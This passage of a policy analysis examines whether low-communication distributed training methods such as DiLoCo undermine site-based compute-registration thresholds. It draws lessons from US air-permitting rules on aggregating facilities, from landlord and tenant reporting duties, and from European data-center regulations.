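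The exchange is large because the gradient has one value for every parameter. For a model with 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, it comes to 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Sending that between two sites takes about 27 seconds at 300 Gbit/s. In a training run that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches, each step takes about 5 seconds. At that pace, accelerators that had to wait for the exchange would be idle for 27 of every 32 seconds. If the sites exchanged results only every 100 steps, the cost would fall to about 0.27 seconds a step, which lengthens the run by roughly 5%. The calculation is:

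t = S ÷ (B × H)

Here t is the communication time per step in seconds, S is the exchange size in gigabits, B is the link speed in Gbit/s, and H is the number of steps between exchanges. For n sites connected in a ring, the result is multiplied by 2(n − 1)/n, which is 1 for two sites and approaches 2 as n grows.

Other ways of dividing a model need even better connections. Engineers can split the calculations within each layer among several chips, but those chips then exchange data many times during each step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that developers therefore keep this traffic inside a server and use slower links for data parallelism. Data parallelism is the easiest method to extend between sites.

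Working in lockstep also makes a large run fragile, since one failed chip can stop all the others. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Companies therefore have a reason to make groups of machines less dependent on each other, even within one building.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method of low-communication training, in which groups of machines work separately for many steps and exchange results only occasionally. It works as follows:

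1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared model, and the sites begin again from there.

In symbols, with M sites, starting parameters θ and site m's parameters θₘ after its H steps, the average difference is:

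Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The outer optimizer could simply subtract Δ from θ, which would give every site the average of all the models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one.

The paper reports tests of the method with eight workers and 500 steps between exchanges, on models of 60 to 400 million parameters. A 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computation and time. Ordinary training that used the same computation for eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. These results show that the method worked on models less than a thousandth the size of the 500-billion-parameter example.

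Later work measured the loss more carefully. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to calculate that training at eight sites instead of one reduces quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralized one.

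### The successors of 2025 and 2026

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, is the most relevant successor for data-center regulation. Its method divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step, so the traffic is steady and continues while the accelerators work. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, and the others catch up later. That program runs on ordinary processors, so a rule that counts accelerators would not cover the machines that connect the sites.

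Google used the Decoupled DiLoCo method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the connections ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s and says existing internet links between data centers can provide roughly that much. The run was about as fast as one with all the chips in the same data center. It was also more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances, but the paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company would reserve extra network capacity for a large conventional run, and Google had not. In a simulation with eight data centers, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s.

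The effect on quality was small. Average benchmark scores were 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with ordinary training, and the two methods performed comparably for models of up to 9 billion parameters. With 16 groups instead of eight, scores fell slightly. These results don't rule out a loss as large as Epoch AI's factor of 1.5, because benchmark scores rise only slightly with extra computation. In one of the paper's tests, giving an ordinary run five times as much data raised its average text score by only 2.7 points.

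Developers can also send less data in each exchange. Google found that sending each value in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the model's error by 0.09%, while 2 bits raised it by 32%. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless trained a 72-billion-parameter model with 2-bit values. Their method sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, stores what it leaves out, and adds most of that to the next exchange.

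| Run | Parameters | Machines | Connection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups, 112 H100s in total | Internet, every 100 steps | 7 of every 45 minutes spent on exchanges |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 groups in 4 US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | Almost no loss of speed |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Groups of at least 8 Nvidia B200s | Internet, every 30 steps, compressed 146 times | Mixed results against centralized models of similar size |
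| Agora | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer GPUs | Internet, hundreds of Mbit/s | 63% of a centralized run's efficiency |

Researchers are still studying how often sites need to communicate. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during training and exchanges results 27% less often than DiLoCo. But many tests are small. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, for example, covers models of up to about a billion parameters.

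None of these studies trained a 500-billion-parameter model this way, but the bandwidth required is feasible by calculation. If each training step took 5 seconds and communication ran in the background, two sites would need a steady 1,600 Gbit/s for ordinary training, 16 Gbit/s if they exchanged results once every 100 steps, and 4 Gbit/s if they also used 4-bit values. The last figure is within the range Google used and far below the 100 and 300 Gbit/s in the US cluster definitions.

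### One company with several campuses

A company with enough money can avoid the loss of quality by building faster links. Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run connects 23 sites in the eastern United States with a 4,800 km fiber network. Each site is near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The sites exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so the model should be as good as one trained on a single campus.

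The model in this plan has 72 trillion parameters, so each link has to carry 6 million Gbit/s. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of a training step, so the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

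Companies have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. The main motive is access to electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is hard to obtain in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because long-distance networks add points of failure and require more engineering work and permits.

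Distributing training this way would do little to keep sites off a register. The smallest of the plan's 23 sites has 300 MW, six times the threshold in NERC's August draft, so all of them would exceed it. But the register would understate the capacity available for a single training run, because it would list 23 separate facilities rather than one 10-gigawatt system.

Splitting the same run across sites below 50 MW would take more than 200 sites, and the network design would no longer work. At the plan's ratios, the racks at a 50 MW site could send about 7.3 million Gbit/s, but the site's links to two neighbors would need 12 million. The company would have to install faster network equipment or exchange data less often.

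### Training over the internet

Volunteers and small companies can't build such networks. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) by ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years at about 60 Mbit/s, the upload speed of a typical home connection.

Methods that require little communication between sites have made smaller multi-site runs practical. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. Its successor, INTELLECT-2, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. More than 800 machines generated the answers using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they didn't have to wait for each update. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, and it has become a larger part of model development.

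Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest training run of its kind. The model scored higher than Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects (67.1% to 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning (80.6% to 84.3%). The two models differ in their data and design, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of distributed training.

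Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, the largest known training run in 2025, or roughly 1,000 times as many. The gap to the largest models of 2026 is probably wider, since Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year.

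Training over the internet has grown faster, about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, it would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the organizers of such training can gather enough hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network of that size could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fifth of the 2023 order's threshold for models. A network with as much funding as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷. The Bitcoin comparison is generous, because people buy Bitcoin machines to earn money, and training networks have yet to offer a comparable return.

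### The case against site thresholds

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centers are easy to detect and belong to few organizations, but that training may no longer need them. If so, a capacity threshold applied to each site separately would lose much of its purpose.

The table is for a company that has the equivalent of 360,000 H100s and wants to do a training run the size of Grok 4's. It assumes 40% utilization at 8-bit precision, 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load, and an efficiency loss that follows Epoch AI's estimates. It also assumes that each of these thresholds applies to every site: 10²⁰ operations per second from the 2023 order, 75 MW from Texas, 50 MW from NERC's draft, and 10 MW from California.

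| Sites | H100-equivalents at each | Connected load of each | Thresholds each site reaches | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360,000 | 432–540 MW | All four | 20 days |
| 4 | 90,000 | 108–135 MW | All four | 27 days |
| 8 | 45,000 | 54–68 MW | 50 MW and 10 MW | 30 days |
| 12 | 30,000 | 36–45 MW | 10 MW | 33 days |
| 60 | 6,000 | 7–9 MW | None | 45 days |
| 22,500 | 16 | About 0.02 MW | None | 143 days |

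Efficiency losses are therefore a poor defense of the higher thresholds. With twelve sites, the company stays under every threshold except California's and finishes less than two weeks later than it would on one site. The losses become severe only when the sites are tiny, and the estimates for tiny sites are the least certain because they extrapolate to thousands of replicas from a trend measured on a few.

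Cost is a better reason to expect that few companies would split up their training just to avoid registering. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the company's chips are worth some $11 billion. A 1.5-fold efficiency loss would waste a third of their capacity, worth nearly $4 billion, and the company would also have to find land, power and staff for eight sites. Companies might still do it if registration led to inspections or a limit on training, or if they wanted to keep a project secret.

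Memory sets a minimum size for some sites. In DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model and the optimizer's records, which together take about three times as much space as the parameters alone. For 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that is 3 terabytes, or the memory of 38 H100s. A site with 16 H100s could hold a model of about 210 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because training needs working memory too. This limit may keep developers from avoiding a 16-chip registration threshold by splitting training across smaller sites, but it would not keep them from avoiding a 50,000-chip threshold that way. Avraham and colleagues also got around the memory limit by dividing their model into seven consecutive parts and giving each machine only one. They compressed the data passing between machines about a hundredfold.

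A supplier that sells one company 360,000 accelerators knows about the sale even if it delivers them to 60 addresses. A threshold on the total capacity a company owns or rents would cover such a purchase without evidence about networks, provided the agency can see sales records and trace subsidiaries. The evidence for applying such a threshold is strongest for new chips from a few manufacturers and weaker for secondhand or rented ones.

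Neither kind of threshold covers a run by many independent owners. INTELLECT-1's groups averaged eight H100s each, half the limit of 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, yet the run used about 6 × 10²² operations, six times the level at which that treaty would require approval. Covenant-72B's groups each had eight B200s, equivalent to more than 16 H100s, so the treaty's limit would have applied to each group. A government concerned about such runs would need a threshold on the training run itself and a duty on whoever organizes it. Organizers are easy to find for public projects such as Covenant-72B, which recruited its participants openly and published the model.

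For now, thresholds of 50 or 75 MW are useful for finding the campuses where companies train their largest models, because companies make those campuses far larger than the thresholds for reasons unrelated to registration. The thresholds are much less useful for ruling out a large training run elsewhere. In Google's experiment, links of a few gigabits per second were enough to train one model across eight groups of machines. The main uncertainty is whether the method works as well on models many times larger than 12 billion parameters.

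## How air-pollution permitting decides what is one facility

US air-pollution regulators have spent more than forty years deciding where one facility ends and the next begins. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a special permit before it builds a "major" source of pollution, meaning one whose potential emissions reach a yearly threshold. eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* gives the main federal rule, 40 CFR 52.21, as of July 9, 2026. The threshold is 250 tons of any regulated pollutant, or 100 tons in listed industries such as steelmaking and oil refining, which do not include data centers. Two plants outside the listed industries that could each emit 200 tons a year can therefore avoid the permit that a single plant with the same total would need.

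The rule uses a source's potential to emit, which is the most it could release given its design and any enforceable limits on its operation. This resembles counting a chip's peak speed instead of its actual use. Without an adjustment, backup generators would count as if they ran all year, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests a default of 500 hours a year in its *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*.

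Suppose the backup generators at each building of the example campus could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides in 500 hours. No building reaches 250 tons alone, but the four neighboring buildings total 400. The regulation combines them only if their polluting activities belong to the same industrial group, are on "contiguous or adjacent" properties, and are controlled by one person or by persons under common control.

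This test resulted from *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), in which a federal appeals court held that EPA could treat several units as one source only if they fitted the Act's terms "building", "structure", "facility" or "installation". According to *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019), the court told EPA to consider proximity and ownership, and EPA wrote the three conditions in 1980 to approximate a "common sense notion of a plant".

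### The same industrial group

Two activities belong to the same group if the first two digits of their Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) codes match. The regulation still uses the government's 1972 list of these codes, as amended in 1977. Data processing is in group 73 (business services), and electricity generation is in group 49.

In 1980, EPA considered a more direct test of whether the activities depended on each other. It rejected the idea because the test would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses", and industry codes were more predictable. EPA did allow for dependence in one case. A support facility takes the code of the activity it supports, and if it supports two, it is grouped with the one that relies on it more.

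A gas-fired power plant next to a data center can be hard to classify. It would probably keep its own code, and so remain a separate source, if it sold most of its electricity to the grid, but a plant built only to power the data center looks like a support facility and would take the data center's code. Parr Brown's *EPA Clarifies Acid Rain Program Applicability for Islanded Power Generation Facilities* describes EPA's July 2026 guidance on a proposed 500 MW plant that would supply only the data center beside it. EPA concluded that the Acid Rain Program, a separate set of rules for power plants, generally wouldn't apply because the plant would have no grid connection. The guidance doesn't cover other Clean Air Act programs, so it leaves open whether the plant and the data center are one source.

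### Contiguous or adjacent land

Contiguous properties touch, while adjacent properties are near each other, but EPA has never set a general maximum distance for adjacency. In 1980 it said only that it didn't intend to combine activities many miles apart, such as those along one pipeline.

EPA soon began considering dependence again when deciding whether operations were "adjacent". In 1981 it decided that two General Motors operations a mile apart were adjacent because they shared a production line and a dedicated railroad ran between them. Similar decisions followed for three decades. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which includes Michigan and Tennessee, overturned an EPA decision on oil and gas sites. The court held that "adjacent" plainly referred to physical proximity and that EPA couldn't use the connections between operations to establish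 adjacency.

EPA tried to follow the ruling only in the Sixth Circuit's states, but another court struck down that policy in 2014 because EPA's own regulations required national consistency. EPA then defined "adjacent" more exactly for oil and gas in *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (Federal Register, 2016). Equipment counts as adjacent if it is on the same site, or if the sites are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment such as storage tanks. EPA required shared equipment as well as proximity because neighboring oil and gas sites are often unrelated, and a test based on distance alone could have combined too many of them.

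For every other industry, the current guidance is a 2019 memo by Idsal, then EPA's acting head of air policy. EPA now considers only physical proximity, though properties separated by a road or similar strip can still count as adjacent. The memo sets no maximum distance because what counts as near may depend on the industry. The railroad would no longer be a reason to treat the General Motors sites as one facility, but a regulator might still decide that a mile was close enough.

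The change affects who needs a permit. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond points out that a broader meaning of "adjacent" makes regulators more likely to combine sources, and therefore to require permits and pollution controls. The National Tribal Air Association objected to the draft in its *Fact Sheet on EPA's Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review* (2018), arguing that separated sources would count as minor and avoid strict controls. The memo isn't binding nationwide, because states that run their own EPA-approved programs don't have to follow it. Virginia's regulator, for example, could still combine two sites a mile apart because they share a production line.

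### Common control

Neither the Clean Air Act nor EPA's regulations define control. In 1980 EPA took guidance from securities law, where control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or otherwise. In later decisions, EPA also considered shared staff and equipment, and whether one company depended on the other. A company could therefore be under common control with its main supplier, even if neither owned any part of the other.

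EPA (2018) narrowed this reading in a letter about Meadowbrook Energy, which planned to turn gas from a neighboring Pennsylvania landfill into pipeline fuel. The two sites touched and shared an industry code, so the decision depended on whether they were under common control. The landfill expected to send Meadowbrook all its gas but could burn the gas in its own flares if Meadowbrook stopped taking it. Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers. EPA found that its precedents could support either answer.

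Under the new reading, one company controls another only if it can dictate decisions that affect whether air rules apply to the other or whether the other complies. Neither influence nor dependence is enough. Meadowbrook and the landfill therefore counted as separate sources. EPA's best argument was that if the two were one source, a landfill official would have to certify Meadowbrook's compliance, at the risk of criminal liability, without access to Meadowbrook's equipment.

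NACAA (2018), the association of state and local air agencies, warned that the narrower reading could encourage companies to arrange ownership and operation with permitting in mind. In its letter, EPA cautioned against using the new reading to divide a source artificially, but regulators may struggle to tell an artificial arrangement from an ordinary contract. If two unrelated companies each ran the generators for two buildings on the example campus, each would have 200 tons and neither would need a major permit.

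A second letter dealt with partly shared control. At a landfill in Janesville, Wisconsin, a separate company, Ameresco, ran an on-site power plant and the equipment that cleaned the landfill's gas, although the landfill was legally responsible for the cleaning. Wisconsin's regulators proposed to treat the two companies' operations as one source because Ameresco's work would determine whether the landfill complied. EPA (2018) replied that sharing control over one activity doesn't put two companies under common control. It advised assigning each activity to a single source, since otherwise the same emissions would be counted twice and the same equipment could face conflicting requirements. Wisconsin could assign the cleaning equipment to the landfill and treat Ameresco's engines as a separate source.

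### Data centers, generators and turbines

All of this still applied to data centers in the fall of 2026. EPA opened a resource page for data center developers in December 2025 (Nasi and Wussow 2026, *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*). The October 1, 2026 version of the page lists the Meadowbrook letter, the Janesville letter and the 2019 memo as guidance on combining sources, and nothing newer. EPA has proposed changing when construction legally begins, but that wouldn't affect what counts as one source.

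The test combines nearby sites that are in the same industry and under common control. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* therefore overstates the help available to developers when it says that EPA's page explains how to avoid adding together emissions from nearby sites under common control. The 2019 memo helps owners whose sites work together but are far apart, and the Meadowbrook letter helps neighbors with separate management.

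Virginia DEQ (2025), the state's environmental regulator, noted that developers often put a new data center close to existing ones, and the agency must then decide whether the development needs one permit or several. If the owner ran all the generators on the example campus, the answer would be fairly clear. The four neighboring buildings would be one source, and the fifth, 10 km away, would almost certainly be another.

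The best-known dispute concerns xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and its two data centers near Memphis. At the first, Colossus 1, thermal images from April 2025 showed more than 30 gas turbines running without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. County officials said the turbines didn't need permits, then permitted 15 of them in July. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but the company placed 27 turbines for it just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, put their capacity at 495 MW.

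In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, the NAACP (2026) alleged that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That averages about 63 tons each, so it would take four typical turbines to reach the 250-ton threshold for a major permit. The claim that the turbines needed one therefore depends on adding their emissions together. This was easy to justify because they stood on one site and served one company, but it was harder to argue that they were stationary. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that the state's regulators held that turbines on tractor trailers needed no permit in their first year.

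On January 15, 2026, EPA repeated its longstanding position that such turbines need permits. Mississippi's air division chief told the Memphis Flyer that he saw no language in the new federal turbine rule requiring them. The state has since permitted 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, with a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. That permit doesn't resolve the lawsuit over the 27 turbines that ran without one.

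The new rule also has a category for temporary turbines, which a site may use for less than 24 months. Clark Hill, a law firm, notes that an owner can't replace one temporary turbine with another to get around the permit requirement. Another firm, Frantz Ward, reports in *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as "Mobile Sources"* a plan to treat turbines as mobile sources, which would go further because the source test applies only to stationary sources. EPA's October list of upcoming actions for data centers doesn't include the plan, so the report is weak evidence of what EPA will do.

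Registration rules could run into the same dispute. Companies can put accelerators in shipping containers, and a definition limited to "buildings" would let them argue that a yard of containers is exempt. A definition covering "any installation, whether fixed or movable" would avoid this.

Southaven also shows the limits of using turbine permits to find data centers that have no grid connection. An agency searching those permits would have found none for the first turbines. The permit for the permanent plant would have led it to a power station in Mississippi, and it would still have needed to trace the computers to Tennessee.

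### Applying the three conditions to computing

Each condition has a counterpart in a rule about computing, but the reasons behind it don't always carry over.

| Condition | Air law in 2026 | Possible computing version | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial group | Matching two-digit code, with support facilities included | Any site with accelerators, whatever the owner's industry | Accelerators in different industries can work on one job |
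| Land | Touching or physically near | Neighboring, or joined by a network used for training | A network can join distant sites |
| Control | Power to dictate decisions that affect air rules | Power to decide which accelerators to install, how to connect them or what they run | Different companies often hold these powers |

Industry codes are the part of the air-permitting test least suited to AI data centers. If a carmaker and a cloud company under the same parent owned neighboring halls of accelerators, their codes would differ, so a rule that required matching codes would count the halls as separate facilities even if one network joined them. The type of equipment is a better test. The idea of a support facility is still useful for a threshold in megawatts. A separate cooling building with a 10 MW load performs no computation, but that load is part of the connected load of the data center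 it cools.

Proximity matters for air pollution because emissions from neighboring plants mix in the same local air, even if the plants are otherwise unrelated. Computing clusters need a link between them to train a model together, and linked clusters can do so even from different regions. A computing rule based only on proximity would therefore combine some clusters that can't work together and separate others that can.

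The connections that EPA now ignores are the ones that matter most for computing. A fiber line between two data centers serves the same purpose as the railroad in the General Motors case. EPA's vague test of whether sites were "related" led to decades of inconsistent decisions and a defeat in court, which is a reasonable warning against using a similarly vague test for data centers. But while "functional interrelatedness" had no unit of measurement, a network rule can specify a link speed per accelerator and the kind of network that counts.

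The oil and gas rule is a better model than the 2019 memo because it combines a distance with a list of shared equipment. For computing, that list might include a training network or a common substation. The rule would need two changes. First, sites that share a training network should count together at any distance. Otherwise, the fifth building of the example campus would stay separate even with a fast link to the other four. Second, the distance should run from wall to wall. EPA measures the quarter mile, about 400 meters, from the center of the equipment, so two 300-meter data halls standing end to end could exceed it with just over 100 meters between them.

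Air regulators also have a check that a computing register would lack. When a company applies for a major permit, EPA recommends modeling the new emissions first and, if necessary, adding background pollution and nearby sources. Pollution from a plant that escaped a permit can still appear in the background measurements. No instrument measures a region's total computing capacity, so a cluster that the register's definition misses may stay unknown unless chip sales or electricity records reveal it.

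Combining too many sites does less harm in a register than in air permitting, where a major permit can require the best available pollution controls and companies therefore contest the boundaries of a source. EPA's greenhouse gas reporting rule is closer to a register because it requires only information, and its definition of a facility is simpler. A facility includes properties under common ownership or control that touch or are separated only by a public road or other right-of-way, whether or not they share an industry code. EPA explains that a hospital with four such buildings is one facility even if no walkway, tunnel or pipeline connects them. The four neighboring buildings of the example campus would also be one facility, and an inspector could confirm this from a property map. Including the fifth building would still require a separate network condition.

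The control condition most needs rewriting for computing. Under EPA's older approach, the three companies at Abilene (Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI) might have been considered under common control because they depend on one another. Under the Meadowbrook reading, the result would depend on their contracts, for example whether OpenAI can require Oracle to install more accelerators or only ask for them. A regulator would have to read those contracts to determine control, whereas an invoice usually shows who owns a chip.

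EPA's argument about responsibility does apply to a computing rule. A landlord may know how much electricity its tenants use but not how many accelerators they have installed, so it couldn't honestly certify the number. On the example campus, the landlord could answer for the generators and the tenants for their accelerators. If each tenant filled two buildings, the campus would be one source under air law but two facilities under a computing rule based on control of the accelerators.

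The advice to assign each activity to one source carries over less well. EPA wanted to prevent double counting and conflicting requirements, but a register imposes no pollution controls that could conflict. Oracle and OpenAI could both report the same accelerators, one as owner and the other as user, and the agency could match the entries by address and serial number. The agency would then learn who owns the accelerators and who uses them, but it must count each one only once when comparing a site with the threshold.

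## Adding up campuses, tenants and common owners

Air-pollution law counts two plants as one only if they are in the same industry, on the same land and under the same control. A computing rule can instead use a single test, adding up accelerators by building, by location, by network, or by the company that owns or controls them. On the example campus, the agency registers zero, four or five buildings, depending on the test.

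Suppose all the accelerators in the example are H100s. Tenant A fills the first two buildings and the fifth, which is 10 km away, and tenant B fills the third and fourth. A fast network joins each tenant's two neighboring buildings, but no network connects A's machines to B's or reaches the fifth building. The threshold is 10²⁰ operations per second.

| Method | What the agency adds up | Largest total at 8 bits | Largest total at 16 bits | Buildings registered at 8 bits / 16 bits |
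|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Each building alone | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0 / 0 |
| Location | The four neighbors | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4 / 4 |
| Network | Each tenant's two joined buildings | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4 / 0 |
| Owner of the chips | A's three buildings, B's two | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 5 / 0 |
| Owner of the buildings | All five | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 5 / 5 |

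At 8-bit precision, one building is below the threshold and any two exceed it, so every method except counting by building registers at least four of the five buildings. At 16-bit precision, it takes four buildings to exceed the threshold, and neither tenant has that many. A rule that combined 16-bit precision with a network test would register nobody on a campus with 120,000 H100s.

Counting by the owner of the buildings gives the largest total but is the least useful for AI oversight. The landlord here owns no accelerators. A landlord with small buildings in twenty cities could cross the threshold by housing hundreds of unrelated tenants. An ownership test for computing has to count capacity by who owns the chips or decides what they run.

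Some definitions, such as Epoch AI's, require buildings to be close together and share an owner or operator. Epoch AI sets no hard limit on distance, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 km, which puts the fifth building just outside. The four neighboring buildings count as one data center if the landlord operates them, but they would count as two, one for each tenant, if the definition accepted only a common hardware owner.

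A rule that accepts either test produces larger groups, sometimes absurdly large ones. If the rule joins buildings that share a location or a chip owner, tenants A and B on the same campus are in one group. If B also rents a hall in Ohio next to tenant C, the group expands to include C and everything C has elsewhere. After a few more steps, it could include much of the colocation industry. The agency can avoid this by calculating each total separately and requiring registration when any one of them reaches the threshold.

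### Landlords, tenants and cloud customers

In colocation, the landlord knows the building's power supply and who rents space in it, while the tenants know their own accelerators and networks. If a tenant rents its machines out as a cloud service, the customer may be the only company that knows what runs on them.

If the duty falls only on landlords, as in California, the agency gets addresses and power figures for every large building but has to estimate their computing capacity. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load, it would estimate 120,000 H100-equivalents for the four neighboring buildings, even if half the racks held hard disks.

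If only tenants have to register, the chip counts will be accurate, but they will cover only tenants that cross the threshold themselves. If six tenants with 20,000 H100s each shared the four buildings, none would have the 50,500 needed at 8 bits, and the whole campus would be missing from the register. That is a serious gap for an agency that wants to know where the chips are, but it might be the right result for one looking for training clusters, since six unrelated tenants can't train a model together unless they connect their networks.

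When both the landlord and the tenants have duties, the site's total can trigger reports from all of them. If the site is large enough, the landlord registers it, names the tenants and tells them that it is covered. The tenants then declare their accelerators. The rule has to require the landlord to notify tenants, because a tenant with 3 MW of machines can't tell whether the whole site has passed 50 MW. The rule could also exempt tenants with fewer than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents, so that a bank with two racks doesn't have to file.

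The agency then has two reports on the same machines, which it can compare but should count only once. If the landlord reports 120 MW of IT load and the declared accelerators account for only 70 MW, either a tenant hasn't filed or the other 50 MW powers ordinary equipment. NERC's separate duties for site owners and operators don't provide this comparison, because both companies may be on the landlord's side of the lease rather than the tenant's.

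Cloud customers are harder to include. A developer that rents 20,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies controls 60,000, enough to cross the 8-bit threshold, but no total based on buildings or chip owners would show it. Rented capacity can also change by the hour. The agency could count only capacity that a customer has reserved for at least three months. It could also have each cloud company report customers above some lower threshold, then add up each customer's capacity across providers. It would have to measure capacity on the same date for every provider, because one chip can serve several customers in a year.

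### Three European rules

European data-center rules divide these duties in different ways. The three rules below all use power as their measure, and their purposes are energy efficiency or cyber security.

| Rule | Quantity | Threshold | Who has duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting regulation | Installed IT power demand | 500 kW | Data-center operator | In force; amendments proposed |
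| German energy efficiency act | Non-redundant connected load | 300 kW | Operators of data centers and of the IT equipment in them | In force; amending bill in parliament |
| UK cyber security bill | Rated IT load | 1 MW, or 10 MW for company-only sites | Data-center operator | Not yet law |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) puts the whole duty on the operator, whether the data center is enterprise, colocation or co-hosting. In a co-hosting data center, the operator supplies the equipment as well as the building. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) reports that the Commission put draft amendments to the regulation out for comment in the spring.

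The EU threshold is hard to apply to colocation because it is based on installed IT power demand, which is the sum of the nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. A landlord needs its tenants' equipment lists to find out whether it has to report. An operator that can't determine installed demand may instead report its rated IT load, the most IT equipment that the building's power and cooling can support. However, the regulation allows this substitute only in the contents of a report, and the threshold refers only to installed demand. A building designed for 800 kW of IT equipment with 400 kW installed is therefore below the threshold.

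The regulation makes other allowances for landlords. In the first two reporting periods, ending with the reports due in May 2025, a colocation operator that couldn't gather enough data to calculate two of the indicators had to estimate and state the percentage of computer-room floor area its data covered. Operators may also collect data from customers through an anonymous internal system. Anonymity doesn't harm energy statistics, which need only the building's total, but an AI regulator using the same system would learn how many machines were in the building without learning whose they were.

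The EU's categories also leave out the customers of a data center's customers. Suppose a campus like Abilene were in the EU and Crusoe, its developer, also ran the buildings. Oracle, which owns the chips, would be a colocation customer. OpenAI would be neither a colocation customer, because it doesn't own the machines, nor a co-hosting customer, because it doesn't get the machines and the building from the same operator. An AI rule needs a category for companies in OpenAI's position.

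The regulation allows one data center to be a group of structures. It describes a campus as "a facility that houses more than one data centre" and requires a separate report for each data center on it, but it doesn't explain how to tell a group from a campus. Two neighboring buildings with 300 kW of installed equipment each could count as one 600 kW data center that must report or as two data centers that needn't. This ambiguity would hardly affect the example campus, where each building has 60 times the threshold.

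Germany has a more practical way to decide which buildings to count together. Its definition also covers a structure or a group of structures, according to Bitkom (2024), the country's digital-industry association. A presentation from IHK, a chamber of commerce, adds a test from a standards body: a building is a separate data center if it contains all the technical equipment it needs to run independently of the others on the land. Two 200 kW buildings that share a cooling plant would therefore be one 400 kW data center, which is above the German threshold. If each had its own cooling, they would be two data centers, both below the threshold.

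An inspector can apply that test with building plans. But the test depends on pipes and power cables, which have little to do with computing, so four self-sufficient buildings count as four data centers even if their accelerators form one training cluster.

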